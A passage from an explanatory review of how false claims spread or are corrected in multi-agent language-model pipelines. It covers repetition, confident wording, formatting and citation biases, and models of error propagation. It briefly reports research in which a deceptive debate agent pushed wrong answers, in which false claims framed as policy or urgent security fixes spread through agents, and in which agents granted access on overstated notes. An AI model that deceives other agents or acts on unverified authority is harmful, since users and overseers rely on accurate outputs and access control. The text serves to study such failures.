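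Liu reports the share of all problems on which every model gave the same wrong answer. A reader with a unanimous answer needs to know instead what share of unanimous answers are wrong. Liu's figures give a lower limit for that share, since the models cannot have been unanimously right more often than their most common answer was right.

| Test | Most common answer right | All gave the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
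|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.6% | 0.4% | at least 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench, harder mathematics | 73.4% | 4.0% | at least 5% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 36.9% | 3.0% | at least 7% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 45.8% | 14.3% | at least 24% |

Roughly a quarter or more of the unanimous answers to the general knowledge questions were wrong. The paper describes shared errors as close to zero in mathematics, but they occurred on a larger proportion of problems in OlympiadBench than in GPQA.

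The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in unclear or novel situations as a possible warning sign. Unanimity does not usually make a claim less likely to be true, but it is a good reason to ask whether the agents checked the claim separately. In most of these studies, the models answered without reading one another's work. An editor that reads a finished draft has already seen the answer, so its agreement is probably weaker evidence than these correlations suggest, unless it reads the accounts before the draft.

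## What makes a restated error look credible

Restating a false claim adds no evidence for it, but people and models may still find the new version more convincing. Experiments have linked this effect to repetition, confident wording and formatting, though its size varies greatly between models.

### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes that experiment, in which college students rated 60 statements across three sessions held two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign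 of truth.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones. The effect is small, but *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found it at every delay tested, from a few minutes to a month. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw statements up to 27 times, and their truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

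The repeated statement doesn't need the same wording. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect of repetition was 0.36 when the wording was identical and 0.63 when it changed but the meaning didn't. Only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording, and the difference was not statistically significant. A person who reads in a report's summary that sales nearly doubled, and reads it again in the conclusion, may therefore find the claim more believable the second time. It is less clear whether a statement about 86.7% growth counts as repeating one about $840 million in revenue, because the two have different meanings.

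The effect also depends on what people do when they first see a statement. It was only 0.10 when they judged whether the statement was true, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was. Proofreading a report for style is also an unrelated task.

Some models also rate repeated claims as truer. Bouleimen and colleagues had four small models play a social media user scrolling through five short news feeds. One post appeared in all five. Each model then rated that post and three new ones for truth and importance, from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher, on average, each model rated repeated posts than new ones.

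| Model | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Bouleimen and colleagues count only Gemma as a clear case of illusory truth, because Qwen's ratings of importance rose even more than its ratings of truth. Qwen may rate anything familiar more highly. But this makes little difference for a false claim passed along a chain of agents, since Qwen still rated repeated claims a full point higher for truth. GPT-5-nano showed no significant effect on truth, so not all language models have this weakness.

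A harder test is whether repetition can outweigh a better source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers measured how much the choice depended on the sources:

source preference = *P*(A, with sources named) − *P*(A, with no sources named),

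where *P*(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. If naming the sources raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the preference for A's source is 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways, while the government table still appeared once.

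| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, credited to one user | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, credited to two users | 33.9 points |

All the models favoured social media over the government whenever the table appeared twice, but kept their original preference when it appeared once with two names on it. A second copy from the same user had about five times the effect of a second user, although it added no evidence.

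Telling the models to weigh the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in Gemma-3-4B by nearly 80%. However, the models had to answer immediately. A model that reasons first might detect that two of the tables are identical.

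An agent in a strict chain may see a claim only once. Repetition is a greater risk where agents read a shared chat or their own stored notes, as in the AI Village, or where a finished report states the same figure in several places.

### Confident wording

Paraphrasing often removes hedges. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what agents do with the more confident version. In the main experiment, an agent decided whether to grant requests from a user called Alice. Its stored notes indicated that she was an administrator, but she was only allowed to view files. The table shows how often five models granted a request they should have refused.

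| What the note said | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| A user states this | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The "system of record" states this | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

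The 81% appears in every column because it comes from Kwon's mix of requests, so it doesn't count as five separate findings. The meaningful result is the drop in the last two rows. "Probably" made all five models more careful, but most of them treated a claim marked "reportedly" like a plain statement. So even if an agent keeps a hedge in its summary, the next agent may ignore it.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds, not to where it came from. The experiment supports the first part better than the second. The plain statement already seems to have led the models to grant everything an administrator could have, which left little room for an official source to raise the rate. The models also had no competing claim to weigh. When Schuster and colleagues gave models competing claims, sources did matter.

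Kwon also compared a remark in its original words with a version rewritten by software. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a casual remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement in every trial. All the notes were labeled unverified. Four of the models wrongly granted 20% to 54% of requests when they read the rewritten remark, but at most 6% when they read the original. Qwen wrongly granted more requests with the original (72%) than with the rewritten versions (34% or 48%). These percentages come from a small set of invented scenarios, so they don't measure how often working agents make such mistakes.

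Confidence can also help an agent win over a group. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one deceptive agent in a debate among models and had it argue coherently and confidently for wrong answers. This lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40%. Letting the agent retrieve documents could make its flawed arguments look more credible, even when the documents were poor. The agent was trying to persuade, so the result reflects its well-chosen arguments as well as its confidence.

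People also respond to tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which readers trusted hedged explanations less and confident ones more, even when the answer was wrong. The illusory truth effect shrank in the few experiments that introduced false statements with phrases such as "it is unlikely that".

### Formatting, length and citations

Developers often use one model to judge another's output, much as a reviewer agent does in a chain. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five such judges on pairs of answers that should have been scored as ties. In 50 pairs, the content was the same but one answer had headings, lists or similar formatting. In another 50, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long.

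The score for each bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. A judge that chose the formatted answer 80% of the time and the plain one 10% of the time, with ties for the rest, would score +0.70.

| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
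| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Content still affected the judges' choices. When one answer was complete and the other had been cut short, they chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

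All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and they judged which answer was better, not whether a claim was true. An editor agent that adds headings to the revenue report may well raise the score a model gives it, but that doesn't mean the model becomes more likely to accept the $840 million figure as true.

Citations are more closely tied to truth than eloquence is, because they suggest that a reader could check the claim. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which model judges were swayed by signs of authority and preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. Reasoning models are still susceptible to biases when they judge, according to research cited in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026).

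Even a model assigned to check citations can approve a bad one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Qian and colleagues in which such models accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. The writer in the revenue example could cite the company's accounts to support the claim of 86.7% growth. The accounts exist and discuss revenue, so a careless check might let the citation through.

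An explanation such as "buying market share" probably makes the growth figure more believable too. But none of these experiments added an explanation to a false figure while leaving everything else the same.

### Labels such as "reviewed"

Ye and colleagues compared experiments in which people received some sign of whether a statement was true when they first saw it, such as a label, feedback or information about the source. Repetition raised later truth ratings by 0.70 standard deviations after a sign that the statement was true, and by 0.43 with no sign. After a sign that it was false, people rated repeated statements slightly lower than new ones. The extra gain from a sign of truth is uncertain, because it disappeared under different assumptions about missing data. Labels marking statements as false had no reliable effect alone, though only five results tested this.

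Kwon tested models with a label that described a stored note as "recorded earlier, not reconciled". The middle two columns below show how often the access agent wrongly granted a request when its note overstated the user's clearance. The last column shows how often it needlessly passed a decision to someone else when the note was correct but labeled.

| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, with label | Needless referrals, with label |
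|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label "not reconciled" made the two Claude models more cautious about both false and correct notes. It did nothing to stop GPT-4o-mini or Qwen from acting on false notes, although the phrase "recorded but never verified" had stopped both almost completely in the earlier test. "Not reconciled" may be too vague a warning.

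None of these experiments used the word "reviewed". In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, titles such as "team leader" made models more likely to adopt an answer, so another label that suggests authority could plausibly do the same. That would be a problem in the revenue report, where a reader who sees "reviewed" may assume that the editor opened the accounts.

### How a claim about a muscle disease became accepted

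Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a similar process among human researchers. He studied the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in and damages the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they made when discussing it.

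The original evidence was mixed. Four papers, all from one laboratory, had laboratory data that supported the claim, though two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. But of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones.

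Many later papers cited review articles, which contained no new data. Greenberg measured the effect by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. If three new papers each cite the same two reviews, and each review cites the same four data papers, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 paths from the new papers to the data. A fourth new paper that cites both reviews adds eight more paths but no new evidence.

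Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths, or chains of citations, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were only 21 critical citations and 28 critical paths by the end. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths. The number of paths exaggerates how much support a reader would see, since nobody reads every chain, but it shows how heavily the literature relied on a few intermediate papers, much as the later agents in a chain rely on one summary.

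The claim also changed as authors restated it. One of the original papers suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as stating that the deposits do come before other damage. Across the literature, 27 papers discussed this timing with 37 supporting citations, nine of them to papers with no statement about timing. Three other papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no amyloid precursor protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

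These habits also appeared in successful grant proposals. Greenberg examined nine that relied on the claim, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported claims as fact.

Greenberg assessed how well the papers supported the claim but did not test whether the claim was true. He inferred the claim's authority from citation patterns, without asking researchers what they believed. The largest difference from the revenue example is that contrary evidence existed and authors left it out. In a simulation where every supportive statement also cited the critical papers then available, five of the six critical papers became authorities too.

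### Rating a claim after every stage

The main objection to applying these experiments to a chain is that most of them change one cue at a time. A chain can change a claim's wording, length and format together, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. Confident wording may matter little to a reader who already believes a claim, and a very precise figure could make a reader suspicious.

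Two studies come closer. Kwon compared a claim before and after only one rewrite. Singh and Pawar tested four stages, but their results don't include how often correct figures were wrongly flagged, so they cannot show whether false claims gained credibility relative to true ones.

A direct test would run true and false claims through a chain of agents and save every agent's output. Raters who don't know which stage an output came from, or whether the claim is true, would then judge how likely the claim is to be true. Each rater should see only one version of a claim, since seeing several would introduce the illusory truth effect.

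Raters also have to answer the same question after every stage, even when the claim changes form. In the revenue example, they could estimate how likely it is that sales grew by more than half. They could base that estimate on the $840 million and last year's revenue, on the 86.7%, or less directly on the remark about market share.

If *F*₁ and *F*₄ are the average ratings of false claims after the first and fourth stages, and *T*₁ and *T*₄ are the same for true claims, the quantity to measure is

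(*F*₄ − *F*₁) − (*T*₄ − *T*₁).

If the average rating rises from 50 to 70 for false claims and from 70 to 80 for true ones, the result is 20 − 10 = 10, which means that false claims gained more. If both kinds rose by 15 points, the result would be zero, even though the chain made both look more credible.

A false claim with no visible flaw should gain credibility about as fast as a true one, because the agents and the raters can't tell them apart. A false claim that starts with a flaw, such as revenue that doesn't match the operating costs, can catch up when a later agent removes the flaw. It could also catch up simply because it starts lower on the rating scale and has more room to rise. In the models that Bouleimen and colleagues found to be affected by repetition, the statements with the lowest ratings gained the most.

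To separate these explanations, researchers could also calculate how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. If this falls from 80% to 60% along the chain, raters have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. A general rise in ratings that left the claims in the same order would not cause that fall. To find out which change made the false claims more convincing, researchers could then restore a lost hedge or remove the headings from the final version, and have new raters judge each edited version.

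## When passing work along amplifies errors and when it corrects them

Some studies find that errors grow as agents pass work along, and others find that they shrink, partly because the studies measure different things. Amplification means that error rises from one stage to the next on a stated measure, and attenuation means that it falls. The misread revenue figure can count as either, depending on the measure. The number of agents relying on it rises from one to four, and revenue that is 75% too high produces a growth rate 13 times the correct one (86.7% instead of 6.7%). But a program that searched the final report for the $840 million figure might not find it, and would then report no error.

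### An equation for adoption

Xie and colleagues model a false claim as an infection that spreads along the arrows between agents. They track *s*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that agent *i* has adopted one particular false claim at round *t*. The model has two rates. Transmission, *β*, is the probability that a message carrying the claim leads its reader to adopt it. Recovery, *δ*, is the probability that an agent drops the claim in the next round, whether because it forgot, corrected itself or checked. The equation is

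*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and now adopts it. The product gives the probability that none of the incoming messages succeeds, on the assumption that each message is an independent attempt.

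Suppose three agents work in a chain, the first certainly holds the claim, *β* is 0.92 and there is no recovery.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.846 | 0.95 |

In the first round, agent 2 adopts the claim with probability 0.92, while agent 3 stays at zero because agent 2 had nothing false to pass on yet. In the second round, agent 2 reads the claim again, and its probability rises to 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.994. Agent 3's probability rises to 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846. Xie and colleagues call the average in the last column the error coverage.

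The rise from 0.92 to 0.994 depends on agents working in repeated rounds. In the revenue chain each agent writes only once, so the probability of adopting the claim would fall from 0.92 for the second agent to 0.846 for the third and 0.779 for the fourth. The error still spreads, because the expected number of agents holding it rises from one to about 3.5 out of four. Amplification in this model means only that more agents hold the claim. The equation has no term for the other half of the snowball effect, in which a claim changes form or comes to look better supported.

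### How Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates

The value of 0.92 comes from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword, such as "#TAG:ABC-1234#", and ran the group for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. For agents arranged in a chain, the best fit was a transmission rate of 0.92 and a recovery rate of 0.005.

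A codeword is a good way to trace who reads whose messages, but the experiment can't show how often agents correct false claims. A codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent has no reason to reject it, and we should expect a recovery rate near zero. Xie and colleagues also fitted the equation to runs with malicious false claims. One analysis gave recovery rates between 0 and 0.02, while another gave 0.08 and 0.10 for two of the same systems, so the estimate is unstable. Transmission also varied between chains, at 0.985 in one and 0.593 in another.

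The fitting method adds another uncertainty because it starts every simulated agent at the average adoption rate that the researchers observed after the first round. The first agent in a chain reads no other agent's messages, so its simulated probability of adopting the codeword can never rise, even though the real agent had the codeword from the start. The fitted curve can therefore match the group average while being wrong about which agents hold the codeword.

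Transmission rates from different arrangements aren't directly comparable. In an all-to-all group, the best-fit rate was only 0.37, but each agent reads four others. If all four repeat the codeword, the probability of adopting it is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 0.84, not far below the chain's 0.92. Four copies of a message probably don't work as four independent attempts, which may lower the fitted rate for each copy.

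### Why the growth threshold fails for a chain

Xie and colleagues also derive a test for whether a small error will spread. When few agents hold the claim, the chances of adopting it from different messages roughly add up, and the equation simplifies to

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*] **s**(*t*).

Here **s** lists the probabilities for all the agents, *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another. After enough rounds, the dominant pattern is multiplied by 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*) each round, where the spectral radius *ρ*(*A*) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. Adoption should therefore grow when *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

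The table applies this test to the codeword experiment, using the fitted rates.

| Five agents arranged as | *ρ*(*A*) | *βρ*(*A*) | *δ* | Does the test predict growth? | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all group | 4 | 1.48 | 0.025 | Yes | 98% |
| Hub with four workers | 2 | 1.34 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | No | 92% |

The test predicts no growth in a chain, even though the codeword reached 92% coverage there. A spectral radius above zero requires a loop, a route by which an agent's message can eventually influence that same agent. A one-way chain has no loops, so every eigenvalue of its matrix is zero whatever the transmission rate. Without loops an error can't sustain itself forever, but to spoil a report it only has to last until the final agent has written. With a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent would still hold the error after five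 rounds with probability 0.975.

Adding one arrow from the last agent back to the first raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1, so the test predicts growth, but the first pass down the chain doesn't change. For a chain that runs once, the useful calculation is the product of the probabilities that each agent adopts the error at its handoff.

The paper's appendix reports how far *βρ*(*A*) exceeded *δ* for one hub and one all-to-all group, but not for a chain. In those two cases, the threshold did not separate systems where the error spread from systems where it didn't. After the researchers added a layer that checked claims, *βρ*(*A*) was still 0.07 to 0.15 above *δ*, but final coverage dropped from 76–80% to 4–18%. The size of the gap seems more informative than whether it is positive. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator, the ratio of *βρ*(*A*) to *δ*, as a heuristic and not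 a calibrated predictor.

### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted an error in systems of three or four agents, built with six different frameworks (software kits for building multi-agent systems). The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it. In the sixth, a LangChain chain of four agents, average adoption was 89%. Including a reviewer agent did not reliably stop the spread.

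The researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which a model has good reason to follow, so the first agent was doing as it was told. The experiment shows how far a claim can spread after that, but not how often an ordinary slip, such as two swapped digits, would spread as far. In separate attack experiments, a plainly worded false claim in a message seldom reached the final output, but one presented as company policy or an urgent security fix usually did. The notice may therefore have spread largely because of its official position.

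In the two frameworks with a central manager, adoption also depended on where the error entered. It was 100% in both when the manager received the notice, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when a worker did. Every worker reads what the manager writes, while a worker's message has to get past the manager before it reaches any other agent.

The adoption equation predicts a much smaller difference. With the hub's fitted transmission rate of 0.67, after two rounds a claim that starts with one of three workers should reach the manager with probability 0.89 and each other worker with probability 0.45. Average coverage would be about 70%. So managers must have ignored or filtered most of what the worker passed on, or the worker seldom passed it on. One worker is 25% of a four-agent team, so the worker must often have failed to adopt the notice in its own instructions, unless the researchers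 left it out of the count.

Xie and colleagues also argue that false claims become harder to reverse over time, which they call consensus inertia. As evidence, they report that the number of "polluted rounds" rose from 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But this measures how much erroneous text the agents had produced before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately. To test for consensus inertia, researchers would have to compare how often corrections succeed at each step.

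The claim-checking layer splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends back those that contradict it. The fastest mode only labels the remaining claims as uncertain, while the strictest mode checks them all.

Under attack, the layer's fastest mode kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% of runs on average, and the strictest in 94%. The abstract's "at least 89%" is therefore the average for the weakest mode, which protected only 58% of runs in one combination of framework and attack. In a comparison without the layer, about 2% of outputs were free of the claim. Detecting false claims without blocking them or sending them back raised this only to 3%.

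The strictest mode used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fastest mode for each usable, uninfected result. The layer could also check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. Like the gates that Singh and Pawar placed at each handoff, the layer had reference material that an ordinary reviewer may lack.

### A falling hallucination score and falling accuracy

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report that hallucination decreased as agents passed work along. They had chains of two or three agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. Across 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly,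 from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

Accuracy did not rise, though it should have if the later agents had mainly replaced falsehoods with truths. The scoring method may explain why. A program splits each answer into single claims and gives each claim two ratings. One depends on how closely the claim resembles the nearest item in a list of reference facts, and the other is a language model's judgement of whether the claim has support. The final score combines the two ratings and averages them over all the claims.

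Resemblance to reference facts is a poor test of truth. A true but unusual detail may score badly because it resembles none of them. A false claim may score well if it differs from a reference fact by only one number, as "revenue was $840 million" differs from "revenue was $480 million". The language model may catch some of these cases, but it can also miss a plausible error.

Because the score is an average, agents can also lower it by deleting claims. Suppose an answer has eight claims that score 0.3 each and two that score 0.9. The average is 0.42. If the next agent drops the two high-scoring claims, the average falls to 0.30, although the remaining eight are no truer. If the deleted claims were unusual but true, the answer has also lost correct information.

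Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They classed 11.4% as deleted and 3.8% as overcorrected, meaning that a sound claim became unsupported or was removed unnecessarily. Only 7.3% became worse hallucinations. The largest group, 35.2%, was classed as "corrected", but the researchers identified corrections from changes in the same hallucination score, so this figure isn't independent evidence that the claims became true.

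So the text probably came to look better grounded without becoming truer. The evidence is indirect, because the accuracy measure also relies on a list of reference facts and may miss true claims that aren't on it, and the drop in accuracy is small. Still, because accuracy fell, the 36% fall in the hallucination score can't be read as a 36% fall in falsehoods.

Another problem with the main comparison is that the model changed at each step. The averages for each model match the averages for each position to six decimal places, which shows that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. In a separate test that varied the order, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last.

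GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so its text scored about 0.09 lower when it had other agents' drafts to work from. That is a little over half of the reported fall of 0.15. The rest may come from finishing with a different model, but this estimate is rough because it compares two experiments.

The three-agent chain scored 0.769 on accuracy, lower than one agent answering by itself (0.792) or one with retrieved documents (0.815). "The Snowball Effect" also announces chains of five and seven agents but reports no results for them, so it is unclear whether the hallucination score would keep falling in longer chains.

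### Repairs and new mistakes

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to tell correction from deletion, because each answer is either right or wrong. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) used them to test a pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. All three see the question. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations.

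An agent repairs a wrong answer by making it right, and harms a right answer by making it wrong. The repair rates look low, from 1.3% to 10.0% depending on the model and role. Reid and colleagues cited this study when they wrote that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

But these rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those the previous agent had already answered correctly. Claude's 10.0% repair rate as executor, for example, matches 79 repairs in 789 questions. All twelve repair and harm rates correspond to whole numbers of questions from AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions, although Barrak describes the rates as covering all the experiments.

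The rates can therefore be converted back into counts. Eight combinations answering 263 AGIEval questions gave 2,104 answers at each stage.

| Agent | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Made wrong | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) | 228 |

The accuracy figures that Barrak gives separately for the eight combinations also imply exactly 228 wrong final answers, which supports this reconstruction. Executors and critics each repaired about 27% of the wrong answers they received, and together they reduced the number of errors by 40%, a much larger correction than the published rates suggest.

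These averages combine very different results for different models. Assuming a planner makes about the same number of mistakes in each pairing, Claude as executor repaired roughly half of the wrong answers it received, while GPT-4o repaired less than a tenth. However, about two-thirds of the mistakes Claude received came from GPT-4o, while three-quarters of those GPT-4o received were its own. Claude may be better at correcting mistakes, or models may spot another model's mistakes more easily than their own, and these results can't show which explanation is right.

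Barrak also credits structured, "accountable" handoffs with gains of up to 36 percentage points over simple pipelines. The largest gain came from three Claude agents on a set of programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But when Claude was the planner, its answers were already right 96.1% of the time before any other agent saw them, averaged over three combinations of agents. So nearly all of the improvement must have come from something before the first handoff, such as different prompts or a clearer answer format.

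The evidence is mixed for the study's claim that simple pipelines perform worse than a competent single model. Three GPT-4o agents in a simple pipeline did better than one GPT-4o on all three tests. Three Claude agents also did better than one Claude on all three, though by a tiny margin on one test. Three Gemini agents did slightly worse than one Gemini on two tests and equally well on the third.

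### When another reviewer makes things worse

Repair and harm rates can be combined to show when an extra agent is useful. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong when the agent receives them, *r* the share of wrong answers it repairs, and *h* the share of right answers it spoils. The share wrong afterwards is

*w*′ = *w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*h*.

Errors fall only if *w* is greater than *h* ÷ (*r* + *h*). With the critics' average rates, *r* = 0.27 and *h* = 0.01, that threshold is about 3.6%.

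Whether such a critic reduces errors overall depends on how often the first agent is wrong. If the first agent gets 18% of its answers wrong, the critic reduces this to about 14%. But if the first agent gets only 0.8% wrong, as Gemini did as planner on the programming questions, the same critic would raise it to about 1.6%. With so few errors to repair, a critic that spoils even 1% of the right answers introduces more errors than it fixes.

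Real rates won't stay constant. A critic may spoil fewer answers on easy questions, and later critics may miss the same errors as earlier ones, as Singh and Pawar's gates did. Repeating the calculation for a long chain of critics would therefore give too optimistic a result.

The formula also covers agents that cannot detect errors. Their repair rate is zero, so each new agent can only leave the number of errors unchanged or increase it. The analyst in the revenue example is one such agent. Barrak's executors could repair errors only because they could work out the answer again.

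### How one run can show both growth and reduction

The studies by Xie, Jamshidi and Barrak contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. In a hypothetical chain of four agents, the first writes ten claims, three of them false. The later agents delete two of the false claims and one true one, but they all rely on the remaining false claim.

| Measure | After the first agent | After the fourth agent |
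|---|---|---|
| Agents that rely on the surviving false claim | 1 | 4 |
| False claims in the text | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| True claims in the text | 7 | 6 |
| A conclusion that depends on the surviving false claim | Wrong | Wrong |

Xie and colleagues count something like the first row, so they would report amplification. Jamshidi and colleagues calculate something closer to an average over all the claims, which would show attenuation. Barrak scores only the final conclusion and would find no change. For someone worried about the snowball effect, the surviving claim matters most, and it can spread even while the average improves.

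The agents also had different opportunities to correct errors. Those in the Jamshidi and Barrak experiments could return to the original question and use their own knowledge of well-documented subjects. An agent can't as easily use general knowledge to reject a notice that a data source has moved, and it has no basis for rejecting a random codeword. Access to the question isn't enough by itself, though. In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, every agent could see the question, but one misinformed agent still sometimes made the group less accurate than if the agents had answered separately.

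Comparisons of final scores, like the one by Kim, Gu and colleagues, can't settle the matter either, because a team's lower score could come from errors that spread, information that agents lost in summaries, or both.

### When one agent or all agents receive the error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested the effect of access more directly by varying how many agents received an error. They planted it either in the input that the agents shared or in the input of just one agent. They used three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and an all-to-all group, to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents.

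Averaged over the six arrangements, an error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had the clean input, so they could correct the mistake or reach the answer without relying on it. When all the agents read the same false input, none had a clean version to compare it with.

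The averages hide wide differences between arrangements of agents. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy with a shared error fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in the all-to-all group, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in an arrangement where agents gave each other feedback.

In the revenue chain, only the retrieval agent misread the accounts, but the later agents never see them, so their situation is closer to that of agents who all receive the same false input.

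### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

Yu and colleagues also asked whether the way individual agents respond to an error can predict the damage to the whole system. Their method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A judge model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. The scores cover four kinds of error, including false statements and material irrelevant to the task.

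The method uses these scores to estimate how strongly each agent reacts to changes in its input, then combines the estimates along the route to the final answer. In a simplified version with one number per agent, suppose one agent's output changes 0.8 times as much as its input and the next agent's changes 0.5 times as much. A change at the start is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times its original size at the end. If the error can reach the final agent by several routes, the method adds their contributions together.

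In matrix form, the combined effect of all the routes is

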